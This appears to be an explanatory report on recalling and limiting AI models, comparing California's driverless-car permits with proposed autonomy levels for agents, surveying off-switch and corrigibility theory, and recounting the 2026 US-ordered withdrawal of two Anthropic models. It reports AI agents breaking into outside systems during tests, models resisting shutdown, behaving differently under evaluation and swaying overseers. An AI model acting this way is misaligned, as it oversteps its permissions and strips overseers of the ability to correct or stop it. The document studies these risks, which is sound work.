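It is also uncertain whether the power to recall a model covers the incidents that made people want it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached outside organisations during tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

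*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) collects opinions on the legal question. The Commission says that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori replies that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release. The Act also exempts research, but Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

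The Commission seems to have the better argument about duties, at least for companies that signed the Code, since Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release. But the Commission cannot recall a model that has no customers, because there is nobody to recall it from. In the July case there was also no model left to restrict, because OpenAI shut down the last known version of its research model on 29 July, four days before the Commission's powers took effect.

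Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can always tell the regulator it has shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, potentially including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such a limit could apply to whichever model the company tested next.

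## Staged permits for driverless cars and proposed levels for AI agents

California already limits driverless cars, and those limits stay in force when a company changes its software. A company must earn permission first to test its cars with a driver, then to test them without one, and then to offer them to the public. The state can withdraw any part of that permission.

### From a test driver to paying passengers

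California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether they may carry passengers, with separate programmes for rides with and without a driver. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a ruling proposed to the CPUC, traces these programmes to two pilots authorised in 2018.

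California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules the agency adopted on 28 April 2026. The table gives the requirements for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage.

| DMV permit | What the company may do | Main evidence it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Let cars drive themselves with a trained person at the wheel, without charging fares | Trials under controlled conditions and a safety case |
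| Testing without a driver | Do the same with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, records of crashes, system failures and hard braking, and a safety case |
| Driverless deployment | Offer the cars to the public | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, records of crashes, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic, and a safety case |

Google judges the safety cases for its own models, whereas under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV judges the company's safety case and may consult outside experts.

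Each permit covers an "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company built the car. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. To add a type of road, a new area or different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the company needs another 25,000 test miles, an updated safety case and the DMV's approval.

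The first domains were small. In 2022, the CPUC issued its first permit for paid driverless rides to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets. They could drive at up to 30 miles per hour between 10pm and 6am, but not in heavy rain or fog, according to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*.

The required test mileage can expose a bad system, but it is too short to show that a good one is safer than a human driver. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a serious crash, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about one serious crash per 17,000 miles. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles. The evidence that a system is safer than a person therefore has to come mostly from the safety case and from monitoring after release. Companies often drive much further than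 the minimum. Waymo, the largest operator, logged more than 13 million test miles and won seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides, according to CBT News.

### Suspensions and recalls

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to Baker, the CPUC had authorised the company's driverless service less than eleven weeks earlier.

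Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. In American car law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect with a remedy, which can be a software update. The cars may stay on the road throughout, so a car recall can be much milder than withdrawing an AI model from its users. The suspension, rather than the recall, took Cruise's cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

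| Recall | Fault | Cars | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | Pulling over after a crash when the car should have stayed still | 950 | Announced about five weeks after the crash |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Installed by late December 2024, about seven months after a federal investigation opened |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed by mid-November 2025, about a month after a federal investigation opened |

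In both Waymo cases, the company had updated its cars before it filed the recall. An update can correct a whole fleet within weeks, which no employer could do with 3,000 human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing its school buses illegally after the update.

In 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The DMV barred the company from freeways starting 11 November because incidents had recurred despite earlier corrective measures.

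The DMV used its power to act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely if operations continue while the DMV investigates. It could also have cut the number of cars, shortened their hours or put test drivers back in. The order covers both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't run driverless cars on the freeways even as a test, but it can apparently still test there with a driver and gather evidence that a fix works. Under the rules, the DMV must lift the restriction once that evidence satisfies it.

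Waymo's permissions took longer to expand than to restrict. The CPUC approved a Waymo request on 14 August, six and a half months after the company filed it (CPUC, 2026). *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the approval widened the service around San Francisco and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego. The freeway ban needed no notice period. It also left the rest of the service running, which makes such a power easier to use because a regulator that can only shut everything down will hesitate to do so over a problem with construction zones.

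### When stopping is dangerous

If a driverless car can't safely finish its trip, it should reach what the DMV calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A safe fallback state like this can be hard to choose. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, but the Cruise car injured a woman further by pulling over when it should have stayed where it was.

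Driverless cars can also be too cautious. When a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic during the emergency. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

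A human check that works for one car can therefore fail for a thousand, because the same event can make them all need help from the same few people. The new rules address part of this problem. Since July 2026, companies applying for driverless permits have had to certify that remote staff will answer emergency services within 30 seconds and can hold a car still or move it as directed. When officials declare an area off limits, the company must tell its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid it. A separate law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

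An AI agent needs a fallback state too. If a hospital's purchasing agent froze, it might leave an order for saline half placed. In a better fallback state, the agent would keep reordering essential drugs in the last approved quantities, sign nothing new and alert a pharmacist. Somebody has to design that state before an emergency, and test whether the pharmacists can cope when every agent in the hospital alerts them in the same minute.

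### Five levels of permission at ExxonMobil

The framework that Zheng and colleagues wrote for ExxonMobil gives AI agents something like an operational design domain. It pairs each level of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5, with the minimum capability an agent needs to operate at that level.

| Level | The person's part | What the agent may do | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work and calls the agent for single tasks | Complete one bounded task | Perception or simple reasoning |
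| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and carries them out | Give advice | Advanced reasoning |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out a workflow, if a person approves its actions or can undo or mitigate them | Planning and using tools |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | Pursue a goal, including through irreversible steps | Planning many steps and coordinating tools |
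| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Run an operation | Monitoring itself and adapting |

If even A1 is too risky, the company redesigns the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay between A1 and A3.

They also grade a group of cooperating agents as one system. In the drilling-data system, each component agent has a capability of 3, but the whole has a capability of 4. Group grading avoids the mistake of grading every agent separately, provided the company knows which agents are working together. It would not have covered the July agents, which were supposed to work alone.

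An agent can move up a level as the company gains confidence and gets better at reversing the agent's mistakes. The framework doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet evaluated it.

### Autonomy that a robot has to earn

Eide and Holt (2026) do propose numbers in *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance). Wybe Labs, the company behind ARC, also drafted two of the three schemes it combines. A safety benchmark tests the AI model, an independent body assesses the whole robot, and the site then authorises one robot to do one kind of task there. A robot authorised to carry boxes unsupervised in a warehouse would have to start again in a care home.

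ARC's levels run from A0, remote control by a person, through assisted work (A1), supervised autonomy (A2) and conditional autonomy (A3) to limited high autonomy (A4). Nothing can qualify for A5, open autonomy, because Eide and Holt think that the evidence can't yet support it. (These labels do not match ExxonMobil's.)

Their example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts at A2, and to earn A3 it needs:

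- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of its behaviour
- at least 98% "fallback integrity", a score that drops when the robot departs from a set response to trouble: secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait
- no unresolved injury or near miss

If the agent's record later deteriorates, it drops a level automatically. This is useful when the people in charge have come to depend on the agent and may be reluctant to demote it.

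In a trial of exactly 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate, a robot that needs one every 100 hours, four times the limit, would average four in the trial. Its chance of having no more than one is e^(−4) × (1 + 4), or about 9%. A robot at twice the limit would pass about 41% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would fail about 26% of the time. The trial would therefore stop most robots that far exceed the limit but would often misjudge those closer to it. A longer trial would help, as would the automatic demotion.

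Eide and Holt call the thresholds informed proposals, "not empirically validated optima". The care-home illustration uses invented scores, so ARC remains untested.

### Combining earned authority with tighter limits

In all these schemes, evidence of good performance widens a system's authority. The argument for tightening has authority shrink as persuasion and planning outgrow people's ability to check them. The two conflict only if one measure of "capability" has to do both jobs. An organisation could instead keep two scores for each task:

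permitted level = the lower of (level earned by reliability, ceiling set by how well people can check)

Suppose the purchasing agent has earned A4 on ExxonMobil's scale, and the hospital then installs a new version that writes more convincing memos. As a test, the hospital plants 40 bad contracts among the agent's proposals. Managers catch 10, down from 30 with the old version. The hospital could lower the ceiling for contracts to A2, so that the agent only advises, and stop it from writing the recommendation. The ceiling could stay at A4 for restocking gloves, where anyone can count the boxes.

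ARC already has ceilings of this kind, although none concerns persuasion. However reliable a robot is, it can't go above A2 if it physically assists people. A robot that learns on site can't go above A3, because its behaviour may drift from what the assessors saw. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets a related condition for power grids and other critical infrastructure, which can be given more autonomy only if people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. The paper makes an exception for jobs such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow and the safeguards have to be built in.

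The harder problem is that persuasion can corrupt the reliability score. ARC counts how often supervisors intervene, and a low count may mean that the robot rarely errs or that it explains its errors so well that nobody steps in. An agent could therefore gain authority by being persuasive, when its persuasiveness is a reason to limit its authority. Intervention counts are safe to use only alongside evidence from sources the agent doesn't write, such as planted errors, stock counts and suppliers' invoices.

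### Where the comparison with cars fails

California's regulators have an easier job than anyone who would license general-purpose AI agents, because driving is one task and outsiders can see most of the failures. No passer-by will notice a purchasing agent sending a misleading email, but a police officer can see a driverless car break a traffic law. Since July, officers who see this have been able to send the company a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

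The state can also count the cars, because companies must list every test vehicle by its identification number and software version. An agent, unlike a car, can run as thousands of copies, so 400 of them could log ARC's 400 hours in one hour. That would provide some evidence about a typical hour's work, but not about what an agent does in its third week or how closely its supervisor is still paying attention by then. A probation period for agents would have to count calendar time and distinct situations as well as hours.

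Driverless cars also do not persuade their safety drivers not to brake, or drive better when they detect that they are being tested. Some of the most advanced AI models do change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so a clean record under supervision is weaker evidence of what they will do without it. Part of an agent's probation would therefore have to be indistinguishable, to the agent, from ordinary work.

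## The off-switch game and why a machine might accept shutdown

An AI agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it will probably fail at the goal if that happens. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent may have this reason even if nobody built in an instinct for survival. It may also have a way to resist, which a driverless car lacks when a regulator takes it off the road.

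*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. It concludes that the machine must be trying to do what a person wants, be unsure what that is, and treat the person's use of the switch as evidence of what they want. Theorists in this field describe machines as having beliefs and preferences, but this need only mean that the machines act as if they had them.

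### Act, switch off or wait

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent has found a supply contract. In the game, it can sign at once without asking the manager, switch itself off, or propose the contract and wait for the manager to either approve it or switch the agent off. The hospital gets a payoff of U if the contract goes ahead and 0 if it does not. The agent is designed to do whatever is best for the hospital, but it is not given the value of U. In the simplest version, the manager knows whether U is positive or negative and decides accordingly.

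Signing is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the agent thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. Without the manager, then, the agent can get at most max(E[U], 0). If it waits, the manager lets good contracts through and stops bad ones, so the hospital gets max(U, 0) in every case. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

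E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain that the contract is good. The manager's decision works like free information, which cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

The result depends on whether the manager's decision follows U. If the off switch worked at random, the agent would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

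### How confidence shrinks the margin

Suppose the contract is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Signing at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting for a perfect manager's decision has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose the manager errs with probability e, whether the contract is good or bad. The manager then approves good contracts with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e. Signing without waiting is worth 6, so waiting is better only if the manager's error rate is below 20%. If the agent is 95% sure that the contract is good, signing is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the error rate is below 5%.

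| Chance the contract is good | Sign at once | Wait for a perfect manager | Wait for a manager who errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should wait only if the manager makes fewer mistakes than the agent would make alone. This is the usual argument for delegating to competent machines, applied to the machine's own decision. As a machine gets better at its job and correctly estimates its improvement, it has less reason to keep its off switch.

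Unequal stakes change the result a lot. If the 5% chance of a bad contract means a loss of 100, signing is worth only 4.5, while waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the manager's error rate. The agent should then wait if the manager errs less than about 34% of the time. So even a confident agent can have good reason to defer to a mediocre overseer if it takes the small chance of disaster seriously.

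Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people go wrong more often when little is at stake. They assume that the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an act worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that chance rises as the act gets better. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good acts from bad. The second is the value that would be lost if the person's corrections were random. In the paper's example of a case where the second term is larger, a driverless car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler doesn't know, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

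Designers can make a machine too unsure of what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how such a machine always hands the decision back and is too inefficient to be worth having. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the loss of value gets steeper as the machine has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents.

They also point out that the person in their game is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. A purchasing agent that can read ten years of the hospital's accounts may not need to learn much from the manager.

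### When the machine can sway the person

In the game, the manager's decision depends only on U, whereas a real manager's decision also depends on what the agent tells them. In experiments, AI models have changed people's minds more effectively than expert debaters have.

Suppose the agent's memos are so convincing that the manager approves everything. Waiting is then worth 6, the same as signing at once. The switch still works, but it no longer protects the hospital from bad contracts. If the manager approves every good contract and catches a quarter of the bad ones, waiting is worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.5, so most of the benefit of having a manager is lost.

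Persuading the manager not to use the off switch has the same effect as disabling it, but looks like obedience from outside. An agent that shared the hospital's aims would avoid doing this because it would lose useful information, whereas an agent with a different aim would gain from it.

This is why theorists ask for more than a working switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word in their title for a system's willingness to accept correction. They set four conditions:

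- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise define corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. "Inappropriately" is hard to define because the agent must be allowed some influence, since even reporting a price to its manager would influence the manager.

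### Why paying a machine to stop goes wrong

Soares and colleagues prove that a machine with one goal for normal operation and a reward for shutting down once someone presses a button can have an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. If the reward is too low, the machine has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the machine has an incentive to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

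In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown the machine's primary goal. A machine that escaped its other limits would then use its freedom to turn itself off. Among other difficulties, Conitzer notes that the machine might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off.

Soares and colleagues also examine a subtler scheme called utility indifference. When the button is pressed, the scheme gives the machine the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed it, so the machine gains nothing by resisting. The machine does shut down when told, but it will not give up even a little utility to make sure that the other systems it builds also stop. It can also gain utility by arranging when the button gets pressed.

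For example, suppose a machine earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected earnings are 5. The machine could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for shutdown would be set at 10. Counting that compensation, building the arm would raise the machine's expected earnings from 5 to 10.

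Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem either, because the machine would still have a reason to look for kinds of influence that the penalties don't cover. They would prefer a machine that never starts looking. That is harder to achieve, but their concern seems right for persuasion, since an agent forbidden to appeal to fear could still overwhelm its manager with figures.

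### If the machine is wrong about what people want

The off-switch game assumes that the machine is honestly trying to serve the person and that its uncertainty is well founded. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls satisfying the first assumption a difficult open problem in itself, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges the second assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In Carey's game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and can advise the machine or tell it to shut down. But one time in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine scores the −50 as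 +54.

A machine with the error takes the risky action whatever the person says. It does not treat an order to shut down as a warning, because its faulty scoring rates the action as good either way. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5 across all games. The person can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average however well they play.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown order, and the person's expected gain is 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, a faulty machine does so and the losses return. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions than a flawless model of human values, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

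The most practical lesson in this literature is probably to prefer a stop that does not depend on the machine's own judgement, such as revoking the agent's only login.

### If the machine knows more than its overseer

A machine may also see things that the person cannot. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that this can change the outcome even when the machine and a perfectly rational person want the same thing.

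In the example, an assistant has code that will delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

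If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant asks before running modern code but runs legacy code without asking. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so the best possible assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

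Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, obvious remedies can make the machine defer less often. In a variant of the game, the assistant asks less often when the person can see the full version number instead of just its first digit. Letting the machine send a few more messages can also make it ask less often.

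Another result is that giving a person more information can make the outcome worse if that person does not consider what a machine's question reveals. Even a helpful machine could therefore have a reason to keep its overseer less informed.

In the model, a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer to the person. But this requires an honest report that the person can absorb, which may be difficult when a purchasing agent has read 50,000 invoices. The model also assumes that the machine and the person share a goal, which is what the hospital most needs to find out. In the file game, always asking lowers the payoff by 0.75. An organisation that cannot tell whether its agent shares its goals could reasonably accept that loss to keep the check.

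### Thornley's theorems and the cost of patience

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) does not assume that the machine wants to help anyone. Thornley looks for a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why such a machine is difficult to design.

Under fairly mild conditions, a machine that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to get the outcome it prefers. A machine that leaves the button alone must therefore have no preference either way, and the next theorem shows how rarely that can happen. Suppose a machine discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the machine can rank or tie every pair of outcomes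 consistently, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those 36 pairs.

The last theorem shows that the more patient a machine is, the more it will sacrifice to control its shutdown button. Suppose a machine would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, as a useful machine should. Then it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Long-horizon planning requires this kind of patience, so the theorem gives a formal reason to expect machines to become harder to shut down as they take on longer projects.

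In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the first theorem describes a machine that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it alone, and still drop it on command. A request to shut down is evidence that a person expects serious harm, and a machine that cares at all about people's wishes should then change its plans. This argument uses the reasoning of the off-switch game and has the same weakness, because Carey's faulty machine learns nothing from the request. Thorstad accepts that some machines might care too little, but says that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue for that separately.

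### Machines that do not rank long runs against short ones

Thornley proposes to avoid the problem by dropping the assumption that the machine can compare every pair of options. A person may be unable to rank two very different careers, and may still be unable to if one of them paid an extra $100 a year. If the person valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra $100 would decide the choice. Philosophers call this kind of preference incomplete.

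In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training machines to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such a machine would prefer five facts to four when both runs are the same length, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. It would then have no reason to give up anything for extra running time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train this into simple game-playing agents and language models. Their method reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which pushes it to choose between lengths at random. According to Thorstad, the game-playing agents learned to do this almost perfectly while still collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

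Thorstad objects that this training makes the agent perform worse. If pressing a button would give an agent time to collect far more coins, a conventional agent presses it, but one trained this way still presses it only about half the time. The loss is real, but it affects decisions about how long the agent keeps running, which the hospital may well want to make itself.

Researchers also disagree about whether incomplete preferences would last. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that machines with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance, or modify themselves, in ways that fill the gaps in those preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems intended to show that the gaps need not lead a machine into strategies that are plainly worse than others open to it. If that is right, a machine would not need to fill the gaps to avoid being exploited, though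 training might fill them anyway.

### What theory cannot settle about trained models

*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that some models interfered with shutdown instructions in up to 97% of test runs. These theorems could not have predicted that figure, because each assumes a machine whose beliefs and preferences the theorist has specified. Developers do not specify a trained model's preferences and cannot yet determine them from its weights.

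It is therefore unclear which theory applies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained systems usually act as if their goals were settled, in which case the off-switch game's incentive to defer disappears. It also acknowledges a rival view, associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that a system could stably accept correction if training rewarded deference and penalised avoiding shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a problem for anyone relying on uncertainty alone. Some of them wrote that the attack was off limits and carried on, so a lack of doubt about the user's wishes does not explain what they did.

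Theory can also overstate the risk that machines will resist shutdown. Thorstad criticises Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's theorem that machines will probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that a machine is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Real models generalise to similar cases better than this assumption implies. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

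The difficulty with training a model to leave its off switch alone is knowing how broadly the lesson will generalise. Thornley points out that a model which never blocks the button in training might have learned a general aversion to interfering with shutdown, or only an aversion to the particular methods its trainers penalised. The second kind of model could still talk its overseer out of pressing the button if its trainers hadn't penalised persuasion.

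## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic removed them for everyone. Theorists of shutdown ask whether a machine would let people stop it, but these models did not resist, and the whole dispute was between people. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Washington had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

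### Three days on sale

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in software. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking.

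| Date (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that Amazon researchers have found a way round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, about 1pm | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Both models are offline |
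| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the problem during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

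Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, but a source at the company said the warning came at 1pm, without details of the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Both sides agree that officials first asked for the models' removal and that Anthropic did not comply. The directive came almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complied within five hours.

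Anthropic's compliance is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, even one offered to hundreds of millions of people, and even when the developer thinks the order is wrong. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July took far longer, but OpenAI had to find every copy, whereas Anthropic only had to close access to two named products. The withdrawal was a recall rather than a shutdown, since the directive did not require Anthropic to destroy the weights or keep its American staff from using them.

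The episode is weaker evidence about how companies would behave under other conditions. Anthropic refused a request but obeyed a legal order a few hours later. It had federal contracts and a planned stock-market listing to protect, and a developer with less to lose might have stalled. The recall was also easy, because few customers were likely to depend on a product after three days and Anthropic's older models were still running.

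### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person", which for individuals means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. It did not bar American users. A German nurse in Ohio could have kept using Fable if she had a green card, but not if she was on a work visa. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

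Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Even a good check would have left many breaches. If 100 million foreign nationals had access (an invented figure) and the check wrongly cleared 1% of them, a million would still have had access without a licence.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the rule could cover people who used a model only through a company's internal tools or agents. Under that reading, a hospital that had built its purchasing agent on Fable would have needed to know the immigration status of everyone who might send the agent a request.

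Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that the order would force Anthropic to do it. That seems likely, since officials had already asked for the models to come down altogether. If so, they used export controls to get a recall that no other law clearly allowed them to order.

On 26 June the government took a narrower approach, clearing particular organisations along with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check nationalities. It could probably have done this from the start for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had approved that model's users individually, but it would have been much harder for Fable 5.

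### Who kept access and what the others lost

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Some early testers also kept access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned it would no longer get access. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who kept the preview.

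Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have been able to use earlier versions (Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Allied governments lost access without warning, according to TechSpot, as did the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

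The recall locked out some of the people best able to judge how serious the fault was, which is a major flaw in this kind of recall. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on Anthropic's foreign employees could also keep out the researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That looks overstated, because Fable had been on sale for three days, Legion could still use older models, and its competitors had lost Fable too. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the ban the company wanted the court to strike down.

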